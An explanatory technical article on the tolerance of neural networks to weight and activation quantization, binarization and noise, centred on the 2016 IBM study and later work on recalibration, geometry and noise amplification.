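# Robustness of neural networks to quantized, binarized and noisy weights and activations

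## Weights, activations and the kinds of distortion

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets them, usually at 16 or 32 bits each, and a large network has billions of them. Much of that precision is unnecessary. Many trained networks lose little accuracy when engineers round every weight to one of sixteen values or add random error to it, and some lose little when engineers keep only the sign of each weight. How much error a network can tolerate depends on the network, the kind of error and where the error enters.

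### What a layer computes

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of many units. A unit receives the numbers x₁, …, xₙ from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight of its own and adds up the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The bias b is another learned number. The unit then applies a nonlinear function to z. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations are recomputed for each input.

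Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs on the training examples are wrong and small when they are right. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats with another batch of examples.

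Many image networks also insert batch normalization between the weighted sum and the nonlinearity. It subtracts the mean μ of the unit's sums over a batch of examples, divides by their standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale g and shift h:

y = g(z − μ)/s + h

Doubling all the weights of a unit also doubles z − μ and s, so y does not change. A distortion that only rescales a unit's weights is therefore harmless if μ and s are recomputed afterwards.

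### Rounding to a grid

Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016), in *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, use the word projection for any function that changes the weights before the network computes with them, and distortion for a projection at test time. The most common one in practice is uniform quantization, which lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. With b bits and a step of Δ between grid points, the rule is

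Q(w) = Δ × clamp(round(w/Δ), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

where clamp replaces any value beyond the two limits with the limit itself. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied this rule to two small language models and set Δ = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1), so that the largest weight lands on the grid. A weight inside the range moves by at most Δ/2. A smaller Δ would round the ordinary weights more finely but push the largest ones back to the edge of the grid, and choosing Δ means trading this clipping error against rounding error.

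When the grid is fine compared with the spread of the weights, a weight is about equally likely to lie anywhere between two grid points. Its rounding error is then roughly uniform between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with a mean square of Δ²/12. The typical error is the square root of this, Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) starts from the mean square figure.

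Each additional bit roughly halves Δ and therefore the error. The signal-to-noise ratios that Khan and colleagues measured in their smaller model correspond to a relative weight error of 0.6% at 8 bits, 2.5% at 6 bits, 11% at 4 bits and 26% at 3 bits. The formula for Δ accounts for how much the error grows as bits are removed. For example, going from 6 bits to 4 makes the step 31/7, or 4.4, times as wide, and the error grows by the same factor.

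Practical schemes refine the grid. Khan and colleagues gave every group of 64 weights its own Δ, so that one large weight coarsens the grid only within its group. A grid can also be shifted away from zero. In an example from Helcig and colleagues, the weights lie between −0.8 and 1.2, so a grid centred on zero has to run from −1.2 to 1.2. This is 20% wider than necessary and makes the mean squared error 44% larger.

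The spacing between values can also be uneven. *QuantForge* (2026) describes the 4-bit format MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share one power-of-two scale and each has a magnitude of 0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The gaps widen towards the top, so large numbers have larger errors.

### Signs, three values, noise and powers

Binarization keeps the sign of each weight and gives all of them one common size, α × sign(w). Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived the best α by minimising the squared distance between the original and the binary weights. For a choice of signs bᵢ = ±1 that distance is

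Σ(wᵢ − αbᵢ)² = Σwᵢ² − 2αΣwᵢbᵢ + nα²

It is smallest when each bᵢ is the sign of wᵢ and α is the average of the absolute values |wᵢ|.

Ternary rounding adds zero as a third value. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet Distillation*, divide each weight by the average absolute weight, round to the nearest whole number, clip the result to between −1 and 1, and multiply by the average. Weights smaller in magnitude than half the average become zero. Three values need log₂3, or about 1.58, bits. Merolla and colleagues used the largest absolute weight in the layer as α, both for signs and for three values. This is a much cruder choice for ternary rounding because it sets every weight smaller in magnitude than half the maximum to zero. With so few values, the grid is too coarse for the estimate Δ/√12 to be reliable.

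The remaining distortions do not restrict a weight to a short list of values:

- Additive Gaussian noise replaces w with w + ασε, where ε is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, α is again the largest absolute weight in the layer, and σ sets the strength. Small weights suffer most in relative terms, and some change sign.
- Multiplicative noise replaces w with w(1 + ηε), so that η is the relative error. Merolla and colleagues used a variant that multiplies each weight by a random factor between γ and 1/γ. At γ = 0.5 a weight may end up anywhere between half and double its value, but it keeps its sign.
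- The power distortion replaces w with α|w/α|^β × sign(w). At β = 1 nothing changes, and at β = 0 only the signs remain. At β = 2 a weight of half the maximum shrinks to a quarter of it.

### A calculation by hand

An example unit has the weights (0.70, −0.42, 0.13, −0.08, 0.31, −0.56), no bias, and the inputs (1.0, 0.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3). Its weighted sum is 0.70 − 0.21 + 0.26 − 0.12 + 0.248 − 0.168 = 0.710.

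For 4-bit rounding the step is 0.70/7 = 0.10. For binarization and ternary rounding the scale is the average absolute weight, 2.20/6 = 0.367. The multiplicative noise moves each weight up or down by exactly 10%, depending on a coin toss, so that the results are easy to check. All six coins are tossed twice. The last column of the table gives the length of the error vector divided by the length of the weight vector.

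| Distortion | Weights in use | Sum | Error of the sum | Error of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, −0.42, 0.13, −0.08, 0.31, −0.56 | 0.710 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.7, −0.4, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6 | 0.610 | −14% | 6% |
| Ternary rounding | 0.367, −0.367, 0, 0, 0.367, −0.367 | 0.367 | −48% | 40% |
| Binarization | 0.367, −0.367, 0.367, −0.367, 0.367, −0.367 | 0.550 | −23% | 52% |
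| 10% noise, first toss | 0.770, −0.378, 0.143, −0.072, 0.279, −0.616 | 0.797 | +12% | 10% |
| 10% noise, second toss | 0.630, −0.462, 0.143, −0.072, 0.341, −0.616 | 0.665 | −6% | 10% |

The two error columns rank the distortions differently. Ternary weights are closer to the originals than binary weights, but they give a less accurate sum here because they set the third weight to zero, and that weight happens to multiply the largest input. Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights by only 6% but the sum by 14%, partly because positive and negative products cancel, leaving a small total that makes the relative error larger.

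Theory predicts the size of the rounding error fairly well even for six weights. If the individual errors are independent, the error of the sum is typically Δ/√12 times the length of the input vector. Here that gives 0.029 × 2.87 = 0.083, while the actual error is 0.100. The same reasoning gives 0.084 for the noise.

Batch normalization with recomputed statistics makes the choice of scale matter less. If α were the largest weight, as in the rule of Merolla and colleagues, the binary sum would be 1.05 instead of 0.55. But all of this unit's sums would grow by the same factor of 1.9, which the normalization divides out.

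### Errors in activations

Merolla and colleagues distorted only the weights. Quantization and noise can also affect the activations, and gaining speed often requires quantizing both, because hardware can do its arithmetic entirely on low-bit numbers only if both factors of each product have few bits. Rastegari and colleagues binarized both weights and activations, which reduces the products in a weighted sum to comparing bits and counting the matches. Wu and colleagues combined ternary weights with 8-bit activations.

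Activations are harder to round than weights because their range depends on the input and isn't known in advance. The inputs in the example run from 0 to 2.0, so a 4-bit grid of sixteen points starting at zero would have a step of 0.13. Suppose the next input contains one activation of 5.0. Static quantization, which fixes the grid beforehand, reduces that activation to 2.0. Dynamic quantization, which measures the range again for each input, widens the step to 0.33, so the other five activations lose precision. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, note that the dynamic method is often more accurate but requires extra computation while the network runs. Kiemes (2026), in *Training Strategies for Binary/Ternary Neural Networks*, gives this dependence on the input as the reason many low-bit methods keep activations at a higher precision.

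The effect of a weight error on the output also depends on the input, even though the weight error itself is fixed. With the inputs (2.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 1.0, 0.2), the same 4-bit weights give 1.390 instead of the exact sum of 1.401, an output error of less than 1%.

### Fixed errors and fresh ones

Rounding produces the same error every time. A network with rounded weights is another network with fixed weights, so running it twice on the same input gives the same wrong sum, 0.610, both times.

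Analog hardware represents weights as voltages, conductances or light. Wang and colleagues distinguish errors in writing a weight, which last until the weight is rewritten, from noise in each readout and in the arithmetic. Noise that changes with each use partly averages out. For example, the two coin-toss results above, 0.797 and 0.665, average 0.731, only 3% from the correct value.

Researchers often treat rounding error as random noise of the same size. Khan and colleagues tested this by replacing the 4-bit rounding errors in Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights, with Gaussian noise of equal strength, drawn once and held fixed. Averaged over four multiple-choice tests, the undistorted model answered 49.4% correctly and the rounded one 35.1%, while two separate draws of noise gave 38.6% and 33.4%. The size of the error seems to have mattered more than its origin, but two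 draws on one small model are weak evidence. The gap between the two draws also shows that a result from a single draw can be misleading.

### Why people distort networks, and when

Networks are quantized mostly to save memory, computation, energy and time. In *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021) calculate that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory to a quarter and the computation for matrix multiplication to a sixteenth. They also note that multiplying, adding and moving data use most of a running network's energy. Wu and colleagues used ternary weights to shrink a small language model from 1.20 to 0.11 gigabytes, and its speed on an ordinary processor rose from 427 to 1,135 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

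In analog chips, distortion is an unwanted side effect that engineers accept because such chips might use less than a hundredth of the energy of digital ones. Researchers were already studying this problem in the early 1990s. *The Effects of Precision Constraints in a Backpropagation Learning Network* (Hollis and colleagues, 1990) simulated learning on a part-analog chip with limited precision. *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalization and Learning Trajectory* (Murray and Edwards, 1992) found that noise on the weights during training made small networks more tolerant of faults.

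Engineers can quantize a network after or during training. Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds a finished network with little or no further data. NVIDIA used PTQ to convert weights and activations of the language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to a 4-bit format. Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding in the forward computation during training, so that gradient descent adjusts the weights to it. A full-precision copy of the weights, called the latent weights, accumulates the small updates. Nagel and colleagues found PTQ sufficient in most cases at 8 bits and recommended QAT for lower bit widths, although it needs more effort and labelled data.

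Developers of the largest open models now use QAT. Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Kimi (2026) announced in July, stores weights in MXFP4 and activations in a related 8-bit format. Its developers trained it with quantization starting at supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. Storing 2.8 trillion weights would take 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and about 1.5 terabytes in MXFP4, including the shared scales.

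*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a more selective method for another language model. It applies MXFP4 only to the "routed experts", which are blocks of weights that the model uses a few at a time. The method targets these blocks because they contain most of the parameters and account for most of the memory traffic when the model generates text. Everything else, including all activations, stays at 16 bits.

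## Measuring the tolerance of a trained network: the 2016 IBM study

Engineers measure a trained network's tolerance by changing its weights by a known amount and counting the additional mistakes it makes on examples outside its training set. Merolla and colleagues at IBM, who worked on brain-inspired chips, did this for image classifiers and shared the results as a preprint in June 2016. *BinaryConnect* (Courbariaux, Bengio and David, 2015) had already shown that a network can work with binary weights if it also uses them during training. The IBM group wanted to know whether such a network also tolerates distortions that were absent from its training, and whether training has to include any distortion at all.

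### Training with one distortion and testing with another

The researchers trained each network under one rule and then tested it under many conditions. During training, the network computed with either projected weights, such as their signs, or unprojected ones. After training, they ran it with its weights unchanged, replaced by their signs, limited to three values, and perturbed by noise. If a network trained on signs still works with noisy weights, it has a tolerance that it was not directly trained to have.

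Weight clipping was a separate choice from projection. It forces every weight back into a fixed range after each update but does not round it, so a network with clipping and no projection computes at full precision throughout training.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. Random guessing gives an error rate of 90%. Training lasted 500 epochs (passes through the training images) without data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images). Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, got an error of 10.41% without augmentation and 8.81% with it, so a fair comparison requires that all the networks use it or none do.

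The IBM recipe closely resembled that of Courbariaux and colleagues, whose network had six layers of small image filters followed by three fully connected layers, with batch normalization. Merolla and colleagues trained six networks and downloaded a seventh, a Network In Network model, as a control that had not been prepared for distorted weights.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an error rate near 10% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points from the choice of images alone. Training the same network again from a different random start would add variation, so differences of half a percentage point between networks are too small to interpret.

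### Varying the strength

The IBM group varied the strength of each distortion and measured the test error at each strength, because a test at a single strength cannot show how much more distortion a network could tolerate before failing.

The power distortion, whose exponent β sets its strength, shows why this is useful. The table shows the effect of applying it to the six-weight unit from the previous section, with the same inputs.

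| β | Weights in use | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70, −0.70, 0.70, −0.70, 0.70, −0.70 | 1.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.70, −0.54, 0.30, −0.24, 0.47, −0.63 | 0.862 |
| 1 | 0.70, −0.42, 0.13, −0.08, 0.31, −0.56 | 0.710 |
| 2 | 0.70, −0.25, 0.02, −0.01, 0.14, −0.45 | 0.584 |

When β is below 1, the small weights grow towards the largest one, and when it is above 1 they shrink, which nearly deletes them. Binarization is one end of this continuous family, at β = 0. If a network's error barely changes across the whole range, its accuracy can't depend much on the exact sizes of its weights.

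### Recomputing the normalization

The sum in the table rises by 48% at β = 0 and falls by 18% at β = 2. Part of this is a change of scale, which batch normalization removes only if its statistics are recomputed. A trained network normally uses the statistics stored during training, which no longer fit once the weights have changed. Merolla and colleagues recomputed them for every distortion.

Recomputing the normalization statistics can restore most of the accuracy lost to noise. In *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020) added simulated analog noise to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The 50-layer network ResNet-50 classified 0.40% of the test images correctly with the stored statistics and 74.54% with recomputed statistics, close to its normal accuracy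 of about 76%.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit for ordinary noise, because the simulated noise did not average to zero. At that strength, it enlarged the weights by 10% on average and varied around that average by only about 2 percentage points, so it mostly rescaled them.

Shomron and Weiser (2020), in *Post-Training BatchNorm Recalibration*, simulated a chip that saves time by running up to four multiplications at once in one circuit, which briefly lowers the precision of each. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.15% to 70.44% with the stored batch-normalization statistics. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 73.49%, recovering about half the loss. The accuracy of MobileNet-v1, a smaller network, fell from 71.68% to 46.09% and rose to 67.80% after recomputation.

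The IBM results therefore describe a distorted network after a small repair. This is a fair test of rounding, because an engineer can round the weights and recompute the statistics once, without labels, before deploying the network. Analog hardware is harder because its errors change over time. Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, stored the weights of a CIFAR-10 network as electrical conductances, which slowly decay. Accuracy fell from 93.75% to 10%, the level of guessing, within about 1,000 seconds. One correction factor per layer kept it above 92.6% for a day, and updating the batch normalization with 2,600 training images kept it above 93.5%.

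### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the test errors of four of the six networks that the IBM group trained.

| Training rule | Undistorted | Signs | Three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no projection | 11.35% | 14.92% | 90.0% |
| Clipping only | 9.97% | 11.32% | 11.2% |
| Signs | 10.64% | 9.95% | 10.4% |
| Stochastic multiplicative rule | 7.64% | 8.25% | 7.88% |

The network trained with signs does slightly better with signs than with its full-precision weights. The full-precision weights are latent weights, which were never used to compute outputs during training, so the network was not trained for the "undistorted" condition. Its 9.95% error is close to the 9.90% that Courbariaux and colleagues reported for the same kind of training.

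Keeping only the signs of the weights raised the error of the network trained with clipping alone by just 1.35 points, even though that network had never computed with rounded weights. Without clipping, the increase was 3.57 points, and ternary weights reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

The 90.0% is probably due largely to the choice of scale, which ties the cutoff for zero to the layer's largest weight, so a few large weights can make the same nominal distortion much harsher. Suppose a layer has a million normally distributed weights. The largest will be about 4.9 standard deviations from zero, and ternary rounding will set every weight within half that distance to zero, which is 98.6% of them. If clipping had limited the weights to two standard deviations, about a third would remain nonzero.

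The comparison with signs does not have this problem, because the recomputed statistics cancel the scale. The fall from 3.57 to 1.35 points is therefore better evidence that clipping increased tolerance than the fall from 90.0% to 11.2%.

The same problem of units arises when noise strength is given as a fraction of the largest weight. In the layer of a million weights, noise at 5% of the maximum is about 25% of a typical weight. Clipping at two standard deviations would reduce this to about 10%. Joshi and colleagues used the same unit and clipped their weights partly because outliers would otherwise let the noise grow uncontrollably. Comparing two networks at "5% noise" therefore requires knowing what the 5% refers to.

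A later experiment supports the view that clipping does more than change the units. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network with random bit flips in its stored weights. When 1% of the bits were wrong, clipping reduced the test error from 32.05% to 8.93%, while the error on undistorted weights rose only from 4.32% to 4.82%. Clipping made the relative errors of the weights larger on average, so smaller relative errors cannot explain the improvement. Instead, the network seems to have learned to rely on more weights. Training rewards confident answers, and when weights are small, a confident answer requires many of them. When the experimenters rewarded confidence less, much of the tolerance disappeared.

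### The stochastic multiplicative rule

The best network in the IBM table used a new training rule. At each step, the rule draws a random value for every weight from an interval that depends on the weight's current stored value. It uses these random values to compute the network's output and gradient, then updates the stored weights. Because the random values change from step to step, the stored weights can do well only if nearby weights do too.

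The resulting error of 7.64% was the lowest then known for CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Courbariaux and colleagues had reached 8.27% with their own random rule. Noise in training often improves accuracy on new images by preventing a network from memorising its training set, so the low undistorted error and the tolerance may have different causes. The other two columns of the table show the tolerance. Replacing the weights with their signs raised this network's error by 0.61 points, and making them ternary raised it by 0.24, although the rule never restricted the weights to either set of values.

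Merolla and colleagues suggested that clipping works as a regularizer (a constraint that discourages overfitting) and that random projections smooth the loss that training minimizes. Their experiments didn't test either idea separately.

### What 0.68 bits per weight means

The most quoted number in the study is that one network still had a test error of 11% with "0.68 effective bits per weight". It comes from a formula in information theory for a signal in Gaussian noise:

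bits = ½ log₂(1 + Q_w/Q_n)

Here Q_w is the mean square of the weights, and Q_n is the mean square of the noise. A normally distributed number with variance Q has an entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of ½ log₂(2πeQ) bits. A weight with independent noise added has variance Q_w + Q_n and entropy ½ log₂(2πe(Q_w + Q_n)). The noise alone contributes ½ log₂(2πeQ_n). Subtracting this leaves the information that the noisy value carries about the original weight, and the factors 2πe cancel.

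Setting the result to 0.68 gives 1 + Q_w/Q_n = 2^1.36 = 2.57, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.57. The typical noise is 1/√1.57, or 80%, of a typical weight. If the weights are normally distributed, about 21% of them change sign. This noise is larger than the error from binarizing the same weights with the best possible scale, which is typically 60%.

By the same formula, the 11% error that Khan and colleagues measured for 4-bit rounding in a language model corresponds to about 3.2 effective bits. This is less than 4 because an evenly spaced grid has to extend to the largest weight, so some of its values cover a range that contains few weights.

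The group obtained the figure of 0.68 bits per weight by adding noise to full-precision weights, and the noisy weights take as much memory to store as the originals. Information theory allows codes that approach this rate for very long blocks of normally distributed weights, but the study does not contain one. Signs take 1 bit each and ternary values take 1.58, before any further compression.

The figure of 0.68 also assumes a normal distribution. For any other distribution with the same mean square, the noisy weights carry less information, so it is an upper estimate. It is most useful as a specification for a noisy memory device, the application Merolla and colleagues had in mind.

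### ImageNet

The group repeated the comparison on ImageNet with AlexNet, a network of 61 million weights that had made deep learning popular in 2012. The usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses.

After 20,000 training iterations, the network without clipping had a top-5 error of 28.1%. Its error was much higher when its weights were reduced to signs or ternary values. The corresponding network on CIFAR-10 had at least tolerated signs, but that result did not carry over to the larger task.

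With clipping, the error was 35% for the undistorted network, 34.7% with ternary weights and 40.5% with signs. The network tolerated these distortions again, but its undistorted error was about 7 points higher than without clipping. Training lasted only 20,000 iterations, or about eight or nine epochs, so slower learning might explain part of this gap.

For the final network, the group loosened the clipping limits during training, multiplying them by 1.4 after 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 iterations. Performance dipped each time and then recovered. They adapted the stochastic rule to three values by setting the middle half of the weights to zero with a probability of 50%. After 150,000 iterations, the error was 26.4% with undistorted weights, 26.6% with ternary weights and 29.2% with weights reduced to their signs. The network also tolerated the power distortion. The network trained without clipping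 reached an undistorted error of 22.5%, which is 3.9 percentage points lower, after only 100,000 iterations.

Later results suggest that this loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least when weights are reduced to their signs. Merolla and colleagues compared their network with an AlexNet that Rastegari and colleagues had trained with binary weights, and quoted its error as 23%. In the final version of their paper, Rastegari and colleagues reported 20.6%, against 19.8% at full precision. Their binary network had a separate scale for each filter and was trained specifically for binarization. Someone who needs only binary weights has little reason to give up accuracy for tolerance of a whole family of distortions.

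### How far the results carry

The study's main finding was that networks trained to tolerate one kind of distortion also tolerate kinds they did not meet in training. Several later experiments agree, within limits. Joshi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in different ways and then simulated moving them to analog memory. The network trained at full precision did worst. A network with 4-bit weights lost more than 1 point of accuracy in the move and one with ternary weights lost less than 0.5, although neither had trained with random noise. The ternary network had started from a lower accuracy, however, and still ended up behind the 4-bit one. On ImageNet, 4-bit training had no clear advantage over full precision, and both networks ended about 6 points behind one that had trained with noise.

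Language models offer some evidence that robustness to noise carries over to quantization, and vice versa. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) trained models to tolerate the noise of analog chips and found that the same models could also be quantized for digital chips. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantized code-generating models generally kept more of their accuracy under random weight noise than the full-precision originals, although both versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama model failed at the highest noise level.

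*Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* reports a clear counterexample. A network trained with a fixed pattern of errors in 2.5% of the bits had a test error of 7.87% with that pattern. Removing more than half of those errors, without adding new ones, raised the test error to 14.14%. The network had apparently learned to rely on the particular errors it trained with. Sign training is also deterministic, but it applies the same simple rule to every weight and leaves no irregular pattern to exploit. This may be why its tolerance extended to other distortions.

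The control network is the weakest point of the study. It was accurate but tolerated distortion poorly, and the study does not show why. Merolla and colleagues attributed the poor tolerance to careful tuning, which is a conjecture. Lin and colleagues did tune the size of their filters and the penalty on large weights, but their design also differed in other ways. They described no batch normalization, so there may have been no statistics to recompute, and they did not clip the weights. They did use dropout, which switches off random activations during training and, if anything, should have helped. Training one design with and without batch normalization would have separated some of these explanations.

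The IBM group left activations undistorted but expected them to be tolerant too. Their tolerance depends heavily on how coarse the rounding is. Joshi and colleagues rounded the inputs and outputs of every layer to 8 bits and lost less than 0.15 points on ImageNet. When Rastegari and colleagues binarized the activations of AlexNet as well as its weights, top-5 accuracy fell from 79.4% to 69.2%.

The study's results may have looked better because it used AlexNet. In the experiments of Rastegari and colleagues, binary weights lowered AlexNet's top-5 accuracy by 0.8 points, but they lowered the newer ResNet-18's by 6.2 points, from 89.2% to 83.0%. ResNet-18 has roughly a fifth as many weights and was already more accurate, so it probably had less redundancy. The error rates from 2016 are of historical interest only, and later networks don't necessarily have the same tolerance.

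Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, made the same kind of measurement on language models with 8 billion weights. They multiplied each weight by a random factor that stayed fixed for the whole test, and repeated the test with three sets of factors. They also ran the main matrix multiplications on a cluster of sixteen analog chips, with an effective noise level of 15%. The score of Llama-3, which writes its answer from left to right, fell from 74.8% to 51.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score of LLaDA, which fills in a masked text over many rounds and can postpone uncertain words, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%.

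In the IBM formula, 15% noise corresponds to roughly 2.7 effective bits per weight, four times as many as the CIFAR-10 network needed. Llama-3 was not trained to handle noisy weights, and a single wrong step can spoil a long calculation. Feng and colleagues estimated that keeping Llama-3's relative loss within 2% would require noise below 3%, or about 5 effective bits.

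## Predicting the tolerance before distorting the network

The IBM experiments did not explain why replacing every weight with its sign, a change of about 60%, can leave a network's answers almost the same. Part of the reason is geometric and applies to nearly any long list of weights. The rest depends on how much the particular network magnifies small errors before they reach the output. Engineers can measure that magnification at full precision and use it to estimate in advance how much noise the network will tolerate.

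### The angle between a weight vector and its signs

The n weights of a unit form a vector w with n components, and their signs form another vector s. Batch normalization cancels the length of the weight vector, so only the angle between w and s matters. The cosine of that angle is

cos θ = (w · s) / (|w| |s|) = Σ|wᵢ| / (√(Σwᵢ²) × √n)

*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) works this out for weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average of |wᵢ| is then √(2/π), so the numerator approaches n√(2/π) as n grows. The average of wᵢ² is 1, so the denominator approaches √n × √n = n. The cosine therefore approaches √(2/π), or 0.798, an angle of about 37°. The sine of this angle is 0.60, which is the 60% error of binarization with the best scale.

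An angle of 37° is small in a space with many dimensions, where unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages zero and typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. A unit in the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network that Anderson and Berg trained has 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights, so two unrelated weight vectors there would typically be within 2° of a right angle. The cosine of 37° is about 0.798, which is 27 times the typical magnitude for unrelated vectors. In two dimensions, all angles between random vectors are equally likely, so an angle of 37° would be little evidence that two vectors are related.

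The weighted sum inherits this similarity. Scaled to length 1, the sign vector is 0.8 times the direction of w plus 0.6 times some direction e perpendicular to w. Its weighted sum with the inputs x is therefore

0.8 × (the original sum, for a weight vector of length 1) + 0.6 × (e · x)

Batch normalization removes the factor of 0.8, and the second term is the error. If the inputs had nothing to do with the weights, the two sums would have a correlation of 0.8 across inputs. Training raises the correlation because it aligns w, but not e, with directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If the original sum typically varies three times as much as e · x, and independently of it, the correlation rises to 0.97.

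Anderson and Berg checked this in a network trained with binary weights and binary activations. The angles between the latent weights and their signs were slightly larger than the predicted 37° in the later layers. The weighted sums before and after binarization were highly correlated in every layer but the first, and few changed sign. The researchers then shuffled the activations at random, which keeps their individual values but destroys the relations between them. This substantially lowered the correlation in the later layers, so the high correlation came partly from the match between weights and data.

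### Why the first layer is different

In the first layer, shuffling the inputs raised the correlation. This layer receives patches of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so three directions account for 90% of the variance of the patches, and the strongest of these correspond to patches of uniform colour. The binarization error can therefore fall on one of the few directions that matter, rather than being spread over many unimportant ones.

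For example, a filter for bright dots might have a central weight of 0.8 surrounded by eight weights of −0.1. These weights add up to zero, so the filter gives no response to a uniform patch. Binarization replaces each weight with its sign, which changes the sum to 1 − 8 = −7 and makes the filter respond strongly to uniform patches.

When Anderson and Berg replaced the signs with the latent weights in all the convolutional layers, performance fell by only 3%, and the first layer caused the entire drop. They recommended leaving the first layer's weights continuous. Their network had binary weights throughout training, so these results do not show that an ordinary network's sums would be preserved equally well.

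### The same geometry at the output of a language model

A language model passes a long vector, called the hidden state, from one block of layers to the next. It then scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's own vector. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit format. This turned the final hidden state by about 12.5°, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points.

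In a space with d dimensions, most of a random rotation is perpendicular to any particular token's vector, so the angle between the hidden state and that vector should change by only √(2/(π(d − 1))) times the rotation, or about 1/90 of it in this model. Chen and colleagues measured an average change of 0.16°, about 1/79 of the rotation.

Even a small change in angle can matter, because most tokens' vectors are nearly perpendicular to the hidden state and their scores are close to zero. The relative change in a score is proportional to the tangent of the angle. With the predicted factor of one ninetieth, a rotation of 12.5° changes the score of a token at 80° by about 1.4% and the score of one at 89° by 14%. High-scoring tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their scores are more stable, but the most likely next token still changed at 8% to 13% of positions, depending on the text.

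Geometry alone can't explain the tolerance of trained networks, because it applies to untrained networks too. Chen and colleagues also rounded a Qwen3-32B with random weights. The relative errors of its weights were nearly the same as in the trained model, but the error in its final hidden state was 5.5 times as large. A prediction therefore has to account for how the errors change as they pass through the network.

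### Amplification

Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this. The method starts by adding noise at every site where a quantizer would act, meaning every weight matrix and every set of activations that enters a matrix multiplication:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + η × rms(xᵢ) × ξᵢ

Here xᵢ contains all the numbers at site i, rms(xᵢ) is their root mean square, which measures their typical size, and ξᵢ contains independent draws from the standard normal distribution. At η = 0.1, every number at a site receives noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the site's typical size. Small weights receive as much noise as large ones, so the noise is more like rounding error than multiplicative noise.

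The tolerance limit η_c is the value of η at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, this is the noise level that reduces accuracy to 50%. Tarawneh calls it the noise floor.

When the noise is small, its effect on the output scores z is the sum of the effects of the individual sites:

z̃ − z ≈ η Σ rms(xᵢ) Jᵢ ξᵢ

The matrix Jᵢ contains the slopes of the scores with respect to the numbers at site i. Some changes in the scores have no effect on the prediction. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves all the probabilities the same. Tarawneh therefore measures the change in the output probabilities p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The amplification G is

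G = √(2 × average KL(p, p̃)) / η, for very small η

Tarawneh measured a G of 3.39 for the language model GPT-2 XL. This means that noise of 1% produces an average divergence of about 0.0006, since √(2 × 0.000575)/0.01 = 3.39.

The noise at different sites is independent, so the squares of its effects add up. G² is a sum of one sensitivity qᵢ for each site:

G² = Σ qᵢ

Fifty sites with a sensitivity of 0.5 each would give G² = 25 and G = 5.

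The last step connects G to accuracy. The size of the disturbance at the output is about ηG. If a network's accuracy depends only on this product, it falls halfway to chance when the product reaches some fixed value Λ. This gives the law

η_c = Λ/G

To measure G, Tarawneh ran image networks on 2,000 test inputs with 0.1% to 1% noise and compared the outputs with the undisturbed ones. This takes seconds and requires no labels. Early estimates averaged over five random draws varied by 10% to 20%, about as much as the differences between networks of different depths, so the final measurements used fifty draws.

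### How depth changes the limit

Each additional layer adds sites, so G² should grow with depth. For a plain network, where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, Tarawneh assumes that noise from any layer reaches the network's output at the same relative strength. G² is then proportional to the number of layers D, and G to √D. Doubling the depth should therefore reduce the tolerance limit to about 71% of its original value.

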